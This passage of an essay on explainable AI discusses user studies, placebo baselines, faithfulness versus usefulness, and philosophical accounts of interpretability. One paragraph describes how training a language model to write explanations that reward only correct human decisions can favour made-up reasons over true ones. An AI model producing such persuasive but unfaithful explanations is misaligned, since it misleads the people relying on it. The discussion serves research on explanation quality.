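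In each of ten rounds, participants saw what both models predicted for one listing, how far each prediction was from the true price, and a bar chart of the features that mattered most to each model. They then said which model they expected to be more accurate on new listings.

Each participant saw bars from one of four sources. For two groups, the bars showed the weights of a linear model, trained with ridge in one group and lasso in the other. A third group saw SHAP values for a separate black-box model. The fourth saw random numbers as a placebo, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of seeing any explanation at all. All the charts had the same design. Some participants saw models with 19 numeric features (the "dense" data), and the others saw models with eight more, including categories such as the type of room (the "sparse" data).

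| Source of the bars | Correct, dense data | Correct, sparse data | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |

Judging by the last column, SHAP helped a little, and the two simple models did no better than random numbers. But the ranking depends on the data. Ridge came first on the dense data and last on the sparse data, where people who saw its true weights did worse than people who saw random numbers.

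Surprisingly, the placebo group, which saw random numbers, gave 60.2% correct answers on the sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants who got nothing from the bars chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although the instructions warned against this. That strategy gives the right answer for five of the ten dense listings and six of the ten sparse ones, very close to the placebo group's scores. SHAP's 69.5% was about nine points above the placebo. Without the placebo group, a reader might have compared SHAP with a coin toss and credited it with almost 20 points.

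Dinu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates the chance of a correct answer from the participant's ability, how easy the listing was, the type of explanation, the type of data and several other factors. Ridge came out best when the other factors were held constant, although it has the lowest overall percentage in the table.

The two results are compatible because "ridge was best" is true only of the dense data. The statistical model's main term for ridge describes its effect on that data, where it beat the placebo by 5.6 points. A separate term describes how the effect changes on the sparse data, where ridge fell 13.5 points below the placebo, a swing of 19.1 points. The overall percentage combines both kinds of data, which puts ridge about four points behind the placebo. The actual model uses log-odds instead of percentage points and also adjusts for factors such as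 education and confidence.

The overall column is also a poor ranking because each type of explanation came with its own pair of models, and some pairs were easier to tell apart. On the sparse data, the SHAP group compared models that scored 0.65 and 0.29 for accuracy, while the ridge group's models scored 0.61 and 0.46. That wider gap may partly explain SHAP's best result. On the dense data, the ridge group's models scored 0.448 and 0.440, so the "right" answer was nearly a matter of chance. But the gap can't explain everything, because it was also much wider for SHAP on the dense data, where SHAP did slightly worse than ridge.

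Participants' accuracy also depended on the listing. A listing one standard deviation easier than average would raise a participant's chance of a correct answer from 50% to about 64%, on a cautious reading of the fitted model. Researchers who used only a few listings could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the explanation.

The experiment is good evidence against using simplicity as a stand-in for usefulness. Ridge was the simplest method, and its bars were perfectly faithful, yet on the sparse data they seem to have misled people. This doesn't show that people can't understand simple models, because spotting the more accurate of two models is a different skill from predicting what one model will do, which the apartment experiments tested. Dinu and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. They measured whether novices could pick the more accurate model from ranked features,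 in one task about prices, and a data scientist might get more out of the same charts.

### Studies without a placebo

Few researchers take the precaution that made this result possible to interpret. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers that, unlike most of the literature, tested explanations on people. They found that most of the studies lacked a baseline or placebo explanations, and that the participants and settings had little in common with real users and applications.

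*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that even comparing an explanation with no explanation is a weak test, because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will make people more satisfied than none. If so, we learn very little about an explanation's content from a study that finds it increases satisfaction.

Comparing an explanation with a placebo can also show that the explanation doesn't help. In one experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), the judges were right 47.9% of the time with real explanations written by a language model, 45.8% with placebos and 45.0% with no explanation. The differences were not statistically significant. The judges were language models, so the result is not evidence about people, but the same design would work with human judges.

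People who use explanation methods at work rarely run such tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the 34 researchers and practitioners in their survey how they had checked their explanations in a recent project, and allowed several answers:

| Check | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with expert knowledge | 15 | 44.1% |
| Sanity checks | 13 | 38.2% |
| Quantitative measures | 12 | 35.3% |
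| No check of faithfulness, or assumed it | 8 | 23.5% |
| A study with users | 4 | 11.8% |

The most common check favours what experts already believe, as does choosing an explanation by intuition. People were no more careful in choosing a method. 18 had picked theirs partly because it was easy to implement or well documented and 16 because it was popular, while 10 mentioned rigorous research behind it.

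Twenty of the 34 said they wanted explanations to increase trust, which makes the missing checks more worrying. Someone who wants to debug a model has a reason to notice a false explanation, because the repair won't work. But a false explanation can increase trust just as well as a true one, and nothing will alert the person who relied on it. The sample is far too small to show how common these habits are in the field.

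### Liking an explanation and benefiting from it

Studies with experts suggest that people's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to its value. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews research in which clinicians used such methods. Heat maps and other attributions were the most common kind, and clinicians generally rated them well, but the more rigorous studies were less encouraging. In one, 35 neurosurgeons made the right diagnosis 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map, so nearly all of the gain came from the prediction. Explanations led some surgeons to change their decisions, but 31% of those changes were wrong.

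*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found a similar split. Participants welcomed explanations of a program's advice about shifts, and several said the explanations made them more willing to follow it. But participants as a group accepted about as much advice as they did without explanations, and were no more confident in their decisions. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the explanation instead of the shift plan they were deciding about. The explanations seem to have replaced part of their checking, which is dangerous if the advice is bad.

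Other experiments have found benefits. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared people who saw no explanation with people who saw feature importance scores or one of two kinds of counterfactual. A refused applicant might learn from a point counterfactual that an income of $42,000 would have led to approval, and from an interval counterfactual that any income between $42,000 and $60,000 would have. Only the interval counterfactuals produced a significant improvement over no explanation, both in people's understanding of the model and in the trust they showed through their behaviour.

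*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a different kind of benefit. Its 48 online participants made parole decisions alone, with a program's recommendations, and with recommendations plus an explanation based on a definition of fairness. Real parole boards might respond differently, but the explanation had a stated purpose, and the experiment tested whether it achieved that purpose.

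So explanations can help, but whether one does depends on details that aren't in the technique's name. Point and interval counterfactuals are both counterfactual explanations, so someone who knew only that an explanation was "counterfactual" could not have predicted the result.

### Judging interpretability by decisions

Orgad and colleagues make usefulness a standard for the whole field. They call interpretability research actionable if its findings about a model lead people to do something they would not otherwise have done, for a purpose outside interpretability. For instance, a company might remove bad training examples, or a doctor might overrule a prediction.

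They grade research on how precisely it describes the action and how well it has tested the action's effects. A paper that gives exact instructions for editing a model and shows that the edit works scores high on both, while one that says its findings "could inform safety research" scores low. Tests must also compare the method with ordinary alternatives, such as rewording a language model's prompt, because a method that beats only other interpretability methods may still be worse than something simpler.

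One objection is that nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful. Orgad and colleagues cite the computer scientist David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research for this reason. They agree that such research has value and that not every paper must lead to action, but they think the field will have more influence if it tracks which findings do.

Usefulness to people is a sensible standard of success, but it can't be the property that makes something an interpretability technique. Orgad and colleagues first ask whether a piece of work aims to explain or analyse a model, and only then whether it is actionable, so they need an independent idea of what explaining a model is before they can apply their standard. They also keep faithfulness as a separate criterion, and point out that an explanation can be faithful to a model and still be unusable.

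Their standard also has a practical difficulty, since an explanation may change nothing because there was nothing to improve. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman describes a way to check for this that she developed with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun. It uses decision theory, which compares choices by their expected results.

SHAP values would be useless to an ideal loan officer who saw every feature of an application and knew exactly how the features relate to repayment. A program can calculate the values from the features and the model, so they contain no information about the applicant that this officer lacks. They can still help real officers, who may overlook a feature or misjudge how much it matters.

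The ideal officer's accuracy also limits how much an explanation can help. Suppose 95% of applicants repay their loans, so a bank that approves everyone is right 95% of the time, and even perfect use of the features would raise this only to 96%. An explanation of the features can then raise the accuracy of an officer who already approves everyone by at most one percentage point, and an experiment that finds no benefit gives almost no information about the explanation. Hullman recommends calculating this limit before recruiting anyone. A second calculation shows how much the features could improve the decisions people already make.

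Dinu and colleagues' experiment has no such limit. Even an ideal reader might not have been able to tell reliably from one listing and a bar chart which model came from Los Angeles. If so, low scores reflect the difficulty of the task as much as the quality of the explanations.

### Interpretation as a clearer explanation

Philosophers have mostly taken the other version of the proposal, which is about understanding. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks are already explainable, because anyone with the parameters can explain an output by listing every step of the calculation that produced it. The list may be billions of steps long, which makes it hard to understand, but they hold that it is still an explanation.

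On their account, to interpret is to turn one explanation into another that is easier to understand. They imagine a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, so that −1 and 1 both give 1. The full explanation is h(x) = |x|, but somebody who cares only about positive numbers can use the simpler f(x) = x, which is correct for those cases. Similarly, the lending rule f = min(1, x1 + x2) simplifies to "approve" for applicants with a high income.

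This account fits many techniques. LIME replaces a model's full calculation with a simpler one near a single input, and a heat map shows which part of the calculation matters for one image. Erasmus and colleagues suggest that a link to greater understanding is "perhaps the only consistent feature" of existing accounts of interpretability. They also accept that understanding varies from person to person, so an interpretation that works for an engineer may fail for a radiologist.

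Beisbart and Räz find the distinction between explaining and interpreting "rather stipulative", meaning that it gives the words a new use instead of describing their existing one. People who want an interpretable model usually want to understand the model itself, not to have an existing explanation clarified. Beisbart and Räz would rather treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as the same and define both through understanding. They mean the kind of understanding one can have of a whole subject, which includes answers to many sorts of questions, not only why something happened.

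Erasmus and colleagues could reply that the list of parameters is the explanation people start with, even if nobody thinks of it that way. This reply works for networks but is strained elsewhere. A biologist who draws a map of ten thousand cells starts with measurements, not with an overly complicated explanation. A four-row lending table is understandable from the outset, and Erasmus and colleagues would count it as trivially interpretable because it already is the clear explanation that an interpretation should produce.

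Their account has a more serious gap. They require the clearer explanation to be suitably related to the original, and they accept approximation as one such relation. If approximation means giving the same outputs, their account would count the surrogate that hid a bail model's use of race as an excellent interpretation.

### False explanations that work

The bail surrogate is a problem for any version of the proposal that doesn't require explanations to be true. The false explanation was more useful than the true one to a company that wants judges to accept its program. Requiring the explanation to be useful to the judges wouldn't solve the problem, because a false explanation can sometimes help the person who reads it. Suppose a heat map wrongly indicates that a model relied on a shadow in an X-ray. The heat map still improves the diagnosis if the radiologist looks there and finds a tumour.

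Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured how much people depend on an explanation being correct. They showed 200 people a series of wavy lines and asked them to predict how an AI would classify each one. The researchers had simulated the classifier, so they knew its rule. Each line contained a peak or a valley that determined its class, among bumps of similar size that had no effect on it. A heat map showed participants where to look, but not whether the feature there was a peak or a valley.

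The researchers then moved the highlighted region so that it covered all or only part of the right place. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and predicted 20 more without it.

| Overlap with the right place | Average correct predictions | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

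Guessing would give 50%. At 70% overlap most of the benefit had gone, and making the heat maps still less accurate did no further harm that the experiment could detect. The difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance. In this task, then, an explanation had to be mostly true to be useful, but a small gain in faithfulness may not have mattered to anybody. (There was no trained model involved, and real attribution methods may go wrong in other ways than by pointing slightly to one side.)

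Accuracy was not enough to make the heat maps useful to everyone either. With perfect heat maps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, and many of the others did little better than guessing. Of those 23, 12 could name the rule, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of the 11 who didn't name the rule may have understood it but been unable to put it into words, while others may have learned to use the heat map without learning what the classifier did.

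People's sense of understanding did little to distinguish these cases. In the group with perfect heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the group with the worst ones, 37% did, although that group's predictions were close to guesswork. Ratings and performance were related only when the explanations were fully correct, and even then mainly among people who predicted well. Baer and colleagues conclude that a high faithfulness score doesn't show that an explanation will help anyone understand a model, and their figures support this.

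Leaving out truth becomes more dangerous when a program learns from people's reactions how to write explanations. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a language model to produce explanations that help people decide whether a text was written by a person or an AI, and tested several versions on 1,277 participants. A pilot study had suggested that explanations from some training methods leaned towards the answer "human". If training rewards only correct decisions, a made-up reason that leads to the right answer gets the same reward as a true one.

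To measure this kind of persuasion, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) recruits people who know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to check the answer themselves, since anyone who can check the answer doesn't need the explanation. It also controls how often the AI is right, because if the AI were nearly always right, people who believed everything would look like good judges.

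The obvious fix is to require that an explanation help people because of what it accurately conveys about the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly hold that faithfulness is usually necessary but never sufficient by itself. To test for usefulness and faithfulness together, researchers could give some radiologists heat maps of the trained model and others heat maps of the same model with its weights scrambled. If both groups found the same number of tumours, the maps might be worth keeping as a guide to where to look, but the benefit would not come from anything the model had learned.

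### One property or several

Even with that repair, the proposal is too broad. Held-out accuracy is true of a model and useful to almost everyone who relies on it, yet nobody calls an accuracy score an interpretation. The red message about an apartment's strange layout removed most of the harm done by showing the model's weights, but it didn't explain the model. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often leave uncertainty estimates out of explainable AI, although such estimates inform a decision more directly than most explanations do. To exclude these cases, the proposal must add that the information has to concern how the model works or why it gave its answer. That is roughly what "interpretable" already meant, so the proposal has not replaced that meaning with usefulness.

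A property that depends on the user and the task can still unite a group of techniques. Poisons have no common chemistry, and whether a substance is poisonous depends on the dose and on who swallows it, but "poison" is still a clear and useful word because the substances share an effect. Interpretability techniques might be united in the same way, by their usefulness to people. But this shared property would tell us little about any particular technique, just as the lethal dose of arsenic for a rat doesn't predict the effect of a mushroom on a person, and toxicologists have to measure each case.

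Pluralists would say that interpretability techniques don't even share an effect. Lipton held that interpretability is several distinct ideas, and Beisbart and Räz allow that a careful account of understanding may produce no unified picture. The experiments support this view more than the definitions did. Seeing two weights made people better at predicting the apartment model's output but worse at resisting its strangest errors. Nine people in Baer and colleagues' experiment predicted the classifier's output well but gave the wrong rule for it. So if "useful" covers predicting a model, stating its rule, catching its mistakes and making better decisions, a technique can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

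Whether these abilities have anything deeper in common is partly an empirical question, and Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a way to investigate it. They imagined a table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and in each cell a measure of how well people did that task with that method. Researchers could then use statistical techniques to search the table for a few hidden factors that explain the results. The factors they suggested include whether the user wants to understand one decision or a general pattern, how much time the user has, how much the user knows, and which part of the problem is left unspecified.

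If the same methods did best at nearly every task, "interpretable" would name a single measurable quality. Dinu and colleagues' results cover only four methods and two kinds of data, and the best method on one kind was the worst on the other. This is only weak evidence against a single quality, because the participants were novices and the pairs of models were not equally hard to tell apart. Testing more methods and tasks would be slow, because each combination needs an experiment with people who are seriously trying to do the task.
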